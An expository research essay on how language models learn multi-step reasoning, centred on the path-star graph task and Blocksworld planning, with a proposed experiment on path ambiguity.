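A small table may not be essential, though. Ye and colleagues state that their conclusions also hold modulo 2003, where each operation's table has about four million entries. Memorizing them would be much harder than learning a rule.

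### Testing the three mechanisms

Chang and colleagues call their taxonomy preliminary and incomplete, and invite others to confirm or refute its usefulness. In the 2025 version of their study, they called the first mechanism "structure-based". The successes in arithmetic fit the taxonomy but don't test it, because all three mechanisms are available at once.

A test could keep one graph with a shared variable and change only the functions:

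t = g3(g2(g1(x1, x2), x2), x3)

Here x2 has two routes to the answer, but every step has only two inputs. The researchers could fill the tables in four ways:

| | Different function at each step | Same function at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Random table | Matching only | Matching and sharing |
| Weighted sum modulo n | Matching and properties | All three |

Written steps made it possible to leave selected entries out of training. If an entry of a random table appeared in the first step but never in the last, only a model that shares the operation between steps could get it right in the last step. If an entry of a weighted sum never appeared in any step, the model would have to infer it from a property of the function.

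Existing results suggest that models do not always share operations when they could. In the parity experiments, a model that had seen position 5 in first and third place could not use it in second place, even with written steps.

Overall accuracy could not refute the taxonomy, because Chang and colleagues attribute any success outside the coverage to some other mechanism. Accuracy on the held-out entries would be more informative. Sharing and properties would be separate abilities if models trained on the same random table at every step still failed on entries they had seen only in another step, while models trained on weighted sums could fill in missing entries. If the two always improved together, there would be less reason to distinguish them.

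## Finding a route through a star-shaped graph

A small transformer learned to work out which quantity to calculate first in the artificial school problems. In the path-star task of Bachmann and Nagarajan, several arms lead out from a central node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given goal. The only hard step is the first, and ordinary training fails to teach it. The answer lists the steps along the correct arm but doesn't show the search needed to choose the first one.

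### An example with five arms

Suppose the centre is node 50, the goal is node 60 and the graph has these arms:

- 50 → 12 → 83 → 7 → 31
- 50 → 64 → 29 → 95 → 18
- 50 → 3 → 77 → 41 → 60
- 50 → 88 → 16 → 52 → 9
- 50 → 25 → 70 → 34 → 91

The prompt lists the 20 edges in random order rather than arm by arm, then gives the start and the goal. The correct answer is 50, 3, 77, 41, 60.

| Node to predict | Node before it | How to find it |
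|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Trace the arm back from 60 |
| 77 | 3 | Follow the only edge out of 3 |
| 41 | 77 | Follow the only edge out of 77 |
| 60 | 41 | Follow the only edge out of 41 |

Five edges lead out of node 50, and nothing near the centre shows which one to take. To choose, the model has to find the edge that ends in 60, then the edge that ends in 41, then the edge that ends in 77. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that predicting the node after 50 requires looking ahead along the whole arm. Each lookup is simple, but the model must complete all of them before it writes that node.

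### How the first choice stays at chance

Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes while it learns to predict the next one. This leads to failure in three stages:

1. To predict 41, the model only has to find the edge that starts with 77 and copy its other end. The same shortcut works for every node after the first choice, and the model soon learns it.
2. Once the model predicts those nodes correctly, they provide almost no further learning signal. They could have helped, because together they spell out the search in reverse.
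3. Only the first choice remains, and the training target shows which node is correct but not how to find it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

They argue that the first node is hard to learn because a partly correct search usually gives no better answer than a completely wrong one. If a model could try ten different operations at each of the three lookups, it would have 1,000 combinations to search, and this number grows exponentially with the length of the arm. They acknowledge an exception for a model that tends to repeat the same operation at every lookup, which would have only ten possibilities to try.

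In their experiments, each model trained on 200,000 graphs and faced new graphs of the same shape. The small transformer and Mamba started from random weights, while GPT-2 Large was already a trained language model. For five arms with four nodes each, as in the example, the models wrote the correct route this often:

| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
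| Correct earlier nodes hidden | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Route written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |

With standard training, the models fitted their training data but chose the correct arm only about one time in five. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first choice, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 99.5% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first choice, the small transformer completed even 40-node routes almost without error, so compounding errors do not explain the failures.

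The first node is hard to predict even on its own. When GPT-2 Large trained on that node alone, with the rest of the route removed, its accuracy was 18.9%. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found the same with a different small transformer, which failed in all 11 runs at each of four graph sizes. The shortcut doesn't add to this difficulty, but it removes the help that the other nodes could have given.

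### Writing the search down

The reversed route is 60, 41, 77, 3, 50. Only one edge leads into each node, so the model can find every step by copying from a single edge. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe this reversed route as the chain of thought that the original answer lacks.

A model can also write the reversed route as intermediate steps, then give the forward route as its answer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can do this on trees, including the switch in direction. In *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), models that learned to write out the backward search solved graphs requiring 20 steps of lookahead after only 20 weight updates.

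Other kinds of working help much less. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained models to list the first and last node of every arm before giving the route. In the example, one entry would be 3 and 60. Choosing the arm would be easy with that list, but the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could list the first nodes in order but couldn't match them with the last ones, because each match still requires tracing a whole arm without writing the nodes in between. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm, not planning.

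### Learning from shorter searches

The other successful repair in the table hides the correct earlier nodes during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced them with a meaningless symbol, so the model had to predict the whole route from the prompt. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first, which suggests it worked backwards from the goal. But the method was unreliable. Mamba failed on every graph, and the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest one, which had two arms and routes of five nodes. GPT-2 Large failed on graphs with 20 arms and on routes of 20 nodes.

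Frydenlund attributes the original failure to too much supervision, because showing the correct previous node turns most of the targets into trivial lookups. Several changes made the task learnable for small transformers, and all of them give the model shorter versions of the same search:

| Change to training | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Hide some earlier nodes | Predicting 41 without seeing 77 takes one step back from 60 |
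| Place the goal anywhere on the arm | With 77 as the goal, the first choice is one step back |
| Mix arms of different lengths | Shorter arms need fewer steps back |
| Rank all the remaining nodes of the route | Before choosing 3, the model must also identify 77 and 41 |
| Add forks to the arms | At each fork, the model must work out which branch leads to the goal |

Two of these changes, varying the goal and varying the length, leave the shortcut available, so training does not have to block it if the model can learn the search in smaller pieces. This is compatible with the original explanation, since hiding the earlier nodes both blocks the shortcut and creates easier searches.

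The form of the prompt also matters, because a standard language model can pass information only forward through the text and so needs different procedures depending on which of two connected edges comes first. In 2024, Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm together and in order, and put the question before the graph. The models then succeeded in every run with two to five arms. But Frydenlund later noted that this layout allows another shortcut, because the first node is always a fixed distance before the goal. Mixing the arms together while keeping each arm's edges in order avoids this shortcut, and also made the task learnable.

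None of the methods worked consistently on larger graphs. Their success also depended on Frydenlund generating new graphs throughout training. With a fixed set of graphs and other details closer to the original experiment, placing the goal anywhere on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

### Predicting more than the next node

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct earlier nodes in the input but trains the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on graphs with two arms and routes of five nodes. With standard training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data was used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples.

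Another experiment used a tree that branches at every node, so a model can't find the next node just by following the only edge. Standard training now improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so the benefit of multi-token prediction doesn't come only from blocking that shortcut.

Huang and colleagues proved that this can work in a simplified two-layer transformer. In their smallest graph, the route is the centre, one intermediate node and the goal. The extra target is the goal, which always occupies the same place in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to that place. The second layer can then find the goal in the edge list and read off the node before it. In standard training, feedback reaches the first layer only through the untrained second layer, and it pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal.

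The proof covers an unusually easy case. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect ordinary models to learn routes this short, because the answer is right next to the goal in the edge list. The theorem shows how a backward search can develop, but it doesn't explain why standard training fails on longer arms. Huang and colleagues found a similar attention pattern, though, in a larger transformer on graphs with five arms.

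Training a model to predict extra tokens is not always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), small models with four prediction heads failed on graphs with five arms, while a model that learned the order of upcoming tokens was always right. *Looking beyond the next token* keeps standard teacher forcing but adds a later node of the route to the training text as a subgoal, which strengthens the learning signal for the first choice. Masked diffusion models can fill in an answer in any order, so they can write the end of the route first. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms, although in some runs they never learned the backward order.

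Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects other tasks in which an early part depends on a later one, such as setting up a plot twist in a story. Frydenlund considers this conjecture unfounded, or at least very limited, because such small changes make the path-star task learnable. Huang and colleagues got mixed results on two other planning problems. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10% to 87% when models had to choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a set of logical conditions, but only from 60% to 65% when they had to combine given numbers to reach a target.

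### How far a model can look ahead

Xu and colleagues kept only the first choice in the target and varied the depth, which is their term for the number of nodes on each arm after the centre. They trained each model on a single depth, so it couldn't learn from shorter arms.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
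| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt, hidden reasoning off | 7 |

The standard is lenient, because a model passes if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms. The five-arm example has a depth of four, just beyond the small transformer's limit. The transformer's partial success at a depth of three is therefore consistent with the complete failure Bachmann and Nagarajan reported on longer arms.

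Fine-tuning directly on depths of six to eight never raised accuracy above chance. But some models that had learned the search on shorter arms did better than chance at those depths, so they could carry out a longer search than they could learn from final answers. Their wrong answers were often nodes on the correct arm but too far out, such as 77 instead of 3, as if the backward search had stopped early. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

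Training on a mixture of shallow and deep searches avoids much of this limit. Xu and colleagues cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found that small transformers trained this way were nearly perfect at 15 or more steps. Each additional step repeats the same operation, so a model that has learned a short search can extend it.

### Graphs stored in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead used one large star graph throughout training and left it out of the prompt. The model learned every edge separately, but its training data included complete routes for only some of the arms. The researchers then gave it the end of an arm whose route was not in the training data and asked for the first node.

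This version was much easier. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba models predicted the first node correctly far more often than chance, and in some cases perfectly. They succeeded even when trained on only the first node of each route, without the rest of the route or any shorter routes to learn from.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by how the models store the graph. An associative memory works like a lookup table of connected pairs, so finding the first node would take one lookup for every edge on the arm. A geometric memory places related nodes close together, even if they never appeared side by side in training. If all the nodes on an arm form a cluster, the model can pick the neighbour of the centre that is most similar to the goal instead of following each edge.

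Such clusters did form, including in models trained only on edges. Models with frozen node representations, which couldn't form clusters, failed to find the first node. The large graphs also required training on each edge in both directions. It remains unexplained why the clusters form, since a lookup table would fit the edges just as well and takes fewer training steps to learn.

This success seems to conflict with the results on two-hop questions about invented facts, where models failed to combine facts they had learned separately. A likely reason for the difference is that each node in the star belongs to one arm, so closeness alone identifies the answer. The invented entities of Zhang and colleagues had many random relations, so closeness could not identify which relation a question asked about.

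### Path reuse and path compression

Storing a graph in the weights can also cause errors. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of error in graphs that are not stars. One, path reuse, occurs when a model follows a remembered connection that the prompt doesn't allow. For example, a model may have learned that John is connected to both Kim and Scott. If the prompt lists only John → Kim and Kim → Scott, a model making this error would still go straight from John to Scott.

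To test this, the researchers built a random graph of ten nodes and listed only some of its edges in each prompt. The models first learned the whole graph and used edges that the prompt didn't list. With enough data, they later got better at keeping to the listed edges. Models trained on only 0.1% of the available examples kept using unlisted edges however long training continued.

Path compression occurs when a model skips intermediate nodes and writes a connection that doesn't exist. Here the models had to write routes from memory through graphs of 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with many internal connections. Accuracy rose to nearly 100%, then fell as training continued. It dropped from 97% to 85% in graphs with 50 communities, and from 100% to 98% in graphs with ten densely connected ones. The most common error was to jump to a node three steps away, often skipping the less connected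 nodes that link communities.

Dai and colleagues suggest that nodes on the same route occur together so often that the model begins to treat them as neighbours. A geometric memory could have the same effect because it makes distant nodes on a route similar, but neither study tested this. Reinforcement learning that rewarded valid edges raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Further training on correct routes added at most about 20 points and sometimes made badly affected models worse.

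The training routes contained every intermediate node, so a model can learn to write all the steps and later start skipping some. The original path-star task doesn't have this problem, because the edges are in the prompt and the models follow them almost perfectly after the first choice.

### Why this is not path ambiguity

Chang and colleagues suggested that path ambiguity might contribute to failures in planning, but models' planning failure on the path-star task has a different cause. The task technically has a shared variable, since the model reads the same edge list at every lookup. But reading the list repeatedly is not the obstacle, because models learn to write the route backwards almost perfectly, and doing so uses the list just as often.

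More training also affects the failures differently. Very long training brought the non-tree model close to full accuracy. On the star graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the smaller models for up to 500 epochs without getting past chance, and Huang and colleagues found that more data didn't help standard training. Additional examples show the non-tree model more entries of its large table, while additional star-graph examples contain the same shortcut as before.

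In both tasks, a list of steps helps only if the model can learn each step from the text before it. In the star graph, the text before the first step contains the edges and the goal but none of the search, so writing out the search solves the problem. In the non-tree task, the text already contains everything needed for the last step, so no step is missing, and the model needs more examples to learn the last step.

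## Planning with stacked blocks

Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table until they form the stacks described in a goal. The answer, called a plan, is a sequence of moves that the rules allow. Chang and colleagues suggested that path ambiguity may contribute to failures on planning problems like this one. Moves in Blocksworld affect later moves by more than one route, but the rules are simple. In 2024, leading language models failed on most problems with up to 20 blocks, but by 2026 some were writing correct plans of several hundred moves.

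### One move in full

The standard version has four moves. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. It holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, give a small example in their prompts. With letters in place of their block numbers, A is on B, B is on C, and C and D stand on the table. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. This takes six moves:

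1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A down.
3. Unstack B from C.
4. Stack B on D.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

Each move has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A block is "clear" if the hand could take it or put another block on it. Move 3 reads the first three facts in this table and changes all five:

| Fact | Before move 3 | After move 3 | Later move that reads it |
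|---|---|---|---|
| B is on C | True | False | None |
| B is clear | True, because of move 1 | False | None |
| The hand is empty | True, because of move 2 | False | Move 5, after move 4 makes it true again |
| The hand holds B | False | True | Move 4 |
| C is clear | False | True | Move 5 |

Move 3 therefore affects move 5 by two routes, because move 5 requires C to be clear and the hand to be empty. Move 3 clears C directly. It also puts B in the hand, so that move 4 can place B on D and leave the hand empty.

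This differs from the non-tree task, where two steps read the same variable. In this version of Blocksworld, every move makes all its preconditions false, so only one later move can use a fact before another has to restore it. The second route exists because one move changes several facts. Choosing the moves involves more reuse, since a planner may need to compare the same goal with the state at every step.

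### Writing the state after each move

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, define the result of a move as

new state = (old state − facts the move makes false) + facts the move makes true

If the model writes the whole state after each move, it can compute the next state in one step from the latest state and the chosen move. This meets the condition that a state must contain everything the next step depends on. To choose the move, the model also needs the goal.

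With n blocks there are (n + 1)² possible facts, or 25 for four blocks. A move changes four or five of them, and the model copies the rest. The new value of a fact depends only on its old value and the move, and a move has at most three preconditions. The same four rules apply to all blocks, so training on blocks A and B also helps with C and D. The random table in the non-tree task has no such rules.

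This advantage depends on how the text represents the state. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), each of the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks has its own number, and a plan is a sequence of these numbers. The numbers don't show which blocks have moved, so a model has to learn the permitted transitions much as it would learn a random table.

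### Prompts for GPT-4 in 2024

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether worked examples in a prompt could teach a model to plan. They wrote prompts ranging from general to specific:

- The most general only adds "let's think step by step".
- A "progression proof" gives the state before and after each move and explains why the move is allowed. This format works for any planning problem of this type.
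- A "universal algorithm" puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks. It solves any Blocksworld problem in at most twice the minimum number of moves.
- A stacking prompt covers only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- The narrowest prompt covers only stacks in alphabetical order.

They compared most of these prompts on 261 problems of the single-stack type, which need no unstacking:

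| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

The examples used stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, while the test problems used 3 to 20. Stechly and colleagues plot accuracy by number of blocks but don't list the figures. Accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the improvement disappeared with more than a few blocks. They concluded that written steps help only when the examples closely match the problem, and that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure.

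The results support this conclusion better for problem size than for problem type. The universal algorithm covers every Blocksworld problem, yet it came within eight points of the stacking prompt on GPT-4 and beat it on Claude 3 Opus. The progression proof, which writes out the full state, did little or no better than the same examples without explanations, and did much worse on Claude 3 Opus. Showing these models what a written state looks like was evidently not enough to make them use it well.

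### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

These scores are now far out of date. PlanBench, a common test of planning in language models, has Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and shortest plans of up to 16 moves. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created much harder ones with up to 477 blocks. They also disguised each problem by replacing all names with random strings. The models could not use tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan. A 2026 revision added newer models:

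| Solver | Blocksworld, of 45 | Disguised Blocksworld, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Across eight kinds of planning problem, it solved 234 of 360 tasks within 30 minutes each, compared with 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the disguised versions. It often identified Blocksworld in its reasoning despite the random names, so it may have used what it learned about the problem in training. But it never identified four of the other kinds, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across those four when they were disguised.

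PlanBench has its own disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of these problems without help and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. The GPT-5.4 score is a doubtful measure of the model's ability, because GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over four PlanBench domains while the smaller and older GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%. The models may have differed in how much they reasoned before answering. Another language model also judged the plans against a reference answer, so it could have rejected valid alternatives.

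Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with many towers and on an equivalent puzzle that involves moving nodes in a graph and never mentions blocks. When towers, their heights and the number of goal blocks all grew together, the model found the shortest possible plan for 16 of 33 Blocksworld problems and 14 of 33 graph problems. In another series, it had to reach one block buried in a tall tower, and its longest correct Blocksworld plan had 619 moves. Successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens per move, which suggests the model worked through the plan step by step.

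### Training on states and checks

Verma and colleagues trained models to check in writing whether each move in a plan is allowed. In the first phase, a model learned from correct and incorrect plans with explanations of why each move was or wasn't allowed. In the second, it wrote its own plans as a chain of steps, each giving the state, the move and the new state. VAL checked each step, and the model trained on the feedback for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 test problems Llama 3 8B then solved in each of three PlanBench domains. The third, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck and plane.

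| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both, told only whether each move was valid | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both, told what was wrong | 94% | 64% | 79% |

GPT-4 improved similarly, from 35% to 91% on Blocksworld. Both phases and detailed feedback helped. However, the experiment didn't include a model trained equally long on plans without explanations or states, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from writing the states.

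A model may also learn to track the state without writing it out. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that after training on valid plans, a model's internal states indicated whether a move was valid and whether certain facts were true. Sometimes they separated valid moves from invalid ones even when the model's output probabilities did not. Training on a wider range of states, for example from random moves, made this internal record more complete.

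Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, went further and trained a small transformer from scratch only on single steps. At each step, the model sees the current state and the goal, and writes the next action and the new state. The program then shows it only the part of the text it needs for the next step. The training plans put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal. Training and test problems both had 5 to 40 blocks, which started in a single stack:

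| Training problems for each number of blocks | 10 blocks | 20 blocks | 30 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | 54% | 0% |

A stack of 40 blocks has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, but 100 examples were enough. Unlike the non-tree model, the Blocksworld model has to learn only a few rules, which its training data repeat thousands of times.

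In the same study, some steps did need unfamiliar entries when the model solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model had to calculate a number that identified the next instruction to read. It solved 92% of problems when the researchers held out 5% of the single steps from training, and 41% when they held out 50%. Most failures came from calculations with unfamiliar numbers. After the researchers changed the format so that the model no longer needed these numbers, it solved every problem with up to 20 disks, even with 15% of the steps held out.

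### Whether the written steps must be correct

In Futuhi and Sturtevant's system, a mistake in the written state is serious because the next step is based on that state alone. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model can still see the original problem and can ignore what it has written.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes instead of blocks. They trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the solution, and others first saw a record of the search by A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. In a third version, each maze came with the search record of a different maze.

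| Training | New mazes of the same kind | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct search record | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| Another maze's search record | 83.3% | 99.5% |

The content of the record therefore didn't have to match the problem. Accuracy fell when a small share of the records came from other mazes and rose again when most of them did, so a mixture was worse than either extreme. This may help explain why a few wrong bridge entities did so much harm in the experiments on invented facts. The model learns to rely on steps that are usually right, but it learns to find the answer in another way if they are always irrelevant.

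It is less clear why irrelevant records help at all. They are still correct searches of other mazes, so they contain general information about how routes work. Writing them also gives the model more computation before it answers. The experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

Prompting gave a similar result on simple tasks. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo tracked coin flips correctly 98.9% of the time when prompted with correct worked examples and 96.8% with incorrect ones. Nobody appears to have run the swapped-record test on Blocksworld states. Detailed feedback helped in Verma and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that correctness matters in Blocksworld, but the feedback also changed what the models learned about the rules.

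### Path ambiguity and other explanations

Chang and colleagues write that path ambiguity "may explain" why models struggle with complex planning even with written steps and huge amounts of training data. They reason that planning requires tracking intermediate states, which several routes can affect. They leave this for future work. One study they cite, by Stechly and colleagues, tested prompts and did not train models on plans.

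Blocksworld has multiple routes, as move 3 shows, but a second route causes difficulty only if the information it carries can vary. In the single-stack problems, the model alternates between picking up a block and stacking it, so the hand is always empty when it needs to be. The model can follow this pattern without tracking the hand. GPT-4 still solved only 3.8% of these problems without examples, so something other than the second route must have caused most of those failures.

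The later successes also count against a barrier in the structure of Blocksworld, which has not changed. But path ambiguity could still have contributed to the earlier failures. Chang and colleagues' results concern models that generalize only by matching fragments of inputs, and newer models may have learned to apply the same rule to any block.

Models may also fail because they do not search. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes failures on Blocksworld partly to models not recovering after a move that makes a necessary precondition unreachable. But every move in Blocksworld can be undone, so no move makes the goal impossible, and the universal algorithm requires no search. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this algorithm.

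Search matters more for short plans. Bohnet and colleagues point out that a set of towers has the same structure as the star-shaped graph, with the table at the centre. To reach a buried block without clearing every tower, the model has to trace that block's tower upward through a shuffled list of facts before it can write the first move. This is the same look-ahead problem as in the star-shaped graph, and writing out the blocks above the goal solves it in the same way. A lack of search could explain long or invalid plans from models that answer directly, but not the failures of models that had the universal algorithm in their prompt.

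Accumulated errors could also explain the failures on long problems, but Stechly and colleagues argue against this using a separate arithmetic task. Every model they tested solved all 118 possible single steps, yet writing out the steps still didn't help on long problems. A constant error rate, as measured on isolated steps, therefore can't explain the failures. The steps could still become less reliable inside a long text, where the model also has to find the right numbers.

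Futuhi and Sturtevant offer a theoretical reason for such a decline. They prove that as irrelevant text builds up, the error rate per step approaches that of random guessing. The theorem holds only under their assumptions and describes the limit. It is too pessimistic for practical lengths, since a model needs an error rate of about 0.1% or less per move to have even a 50% chance of completing 619 moves.

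Results for tall towers suggest that isolated errors matter in very long plans. Bohnet and colleagues list the lengths of 20 invalid Blocksworld plans, and 10 have exactly as many moves as the shortest correct plan, so they probably went wrong at only a few points. Others were far too short, including one of 55 moves where 1,321 were needed, which looks more like a complete breakdown.

Unfamiliar problem size is the explanation that best fits the 2024 results, because the prompts showed two or three blocks and accuracy fell as the number grew. Trained models showed the same pattern in the maze experiments. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, it solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those requiring 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 solved only 35% of Verma and colleagues'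 Blocksworld problems before the extra training, and those came from a benchmark of small problems. Practice in checking moves raised this to 91%, so these models may not have learned to apply the rules reliably.

Futuhi and Sturtevant's small transformer faced none of these three difficulties, because it followed a fixed strategy, received only the text it needed and worked on problems of familiar sizes. There were still multiple routes between moves, but it solved every test problem when it had enough training data. This is good evidence that multiple routes do little harm when each step follows a small rule and the model can read the current state.

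The closest existing test of greater dependence between moves is a variant by Bohnet and colleagues in which each tower contains two goal blocks instead of one, so clearing a tower for one goal block also affects the other. Their main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both versions, but their detailed results show 14 of 43 problems solved with one goal block per tower and 18 of 50 with two. Among problems whose shortest plan has at most 270 moves, Gemini 3 Pro solved all 7 with one goal block per tower and 11 of the 12 with two. It found the shortest plan for 5 of the 7 but only 3 of the 12. The extra dependence seems to have made plans less efficient without making them much less likely to work. However, the two versions also differ in the number of goal blocks and the best strategy.

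### An experiment that varies only reuse

A cleaner test would compare plans with the same length and step size that differ in how often they use the same variable. One way to create such plans is to add coloured lamps to Blocksworld.

Suppose 12 blocks start on the table and have to be moved, in alphabetical order, onto three towers. Each block has a tag that names one of 12 lamps, and each lamp is red, green or blue. A fixed lookup table with nine entries determines each block's tower from the previous block's tower and the colour of the lamp named on the tag. For any one colour, the three possible previous towers lead to three different next towers, so early placements still affect later ones.

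Every plan has 24 moves, because each block has to be picked up and stacked. The researchers would then compare three versions:

| Version | Colours of the 12 lamps | Lamps named on the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Independent | All 12, one block each |
| Matched | Six pairs with the same colour | All 12, one block each |
| Shared | Six pairs with the same colour | One from each pair, two blocks each |

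In the shared version, a lamp affects a later choice in two ways. It helps determine where the first of its two blocks goes, which influences all the following choices, and the model reads it again for the second block. Sharing also reduces the number of independent colours from 12 to 6, so a matched version is needed. It has the same colours as the shared version, but the model reads each lamp only once. The pairs should change from problem to problem so that the model can't memorize them.

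One group of models would learn only the plans, and another would also learn to write the state after each move. The test would use new problems with 12 blocks, so an unfamiliar problem size could not explain errors, and the fixed order would remove the need for search. The researchers would give the model the correct text up to each choice and measure the accuracy of that choice, so that earlier errors could not affect it.

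If path ambiguity harms planning, accuracy should be lower in the shared version than in the separate one, even though the shared version has fewer combinations to learn. If the matched version were just as hard as the shared one, the difficulty would come from the same colour mattering twice, but if only the shared version were hard, it would come from reading the same lamp again.

The researchers could then repeat the test with 50 colours and 50 towers, enlarging the table from 9 entries to 2,500. The results on Blocksworld and arithmetic suggest that sharing would make little difference with the small table. If sharing lowered accuracy only with the large table, reuse would be a problem mainly when the steps themselves are hard to learn.
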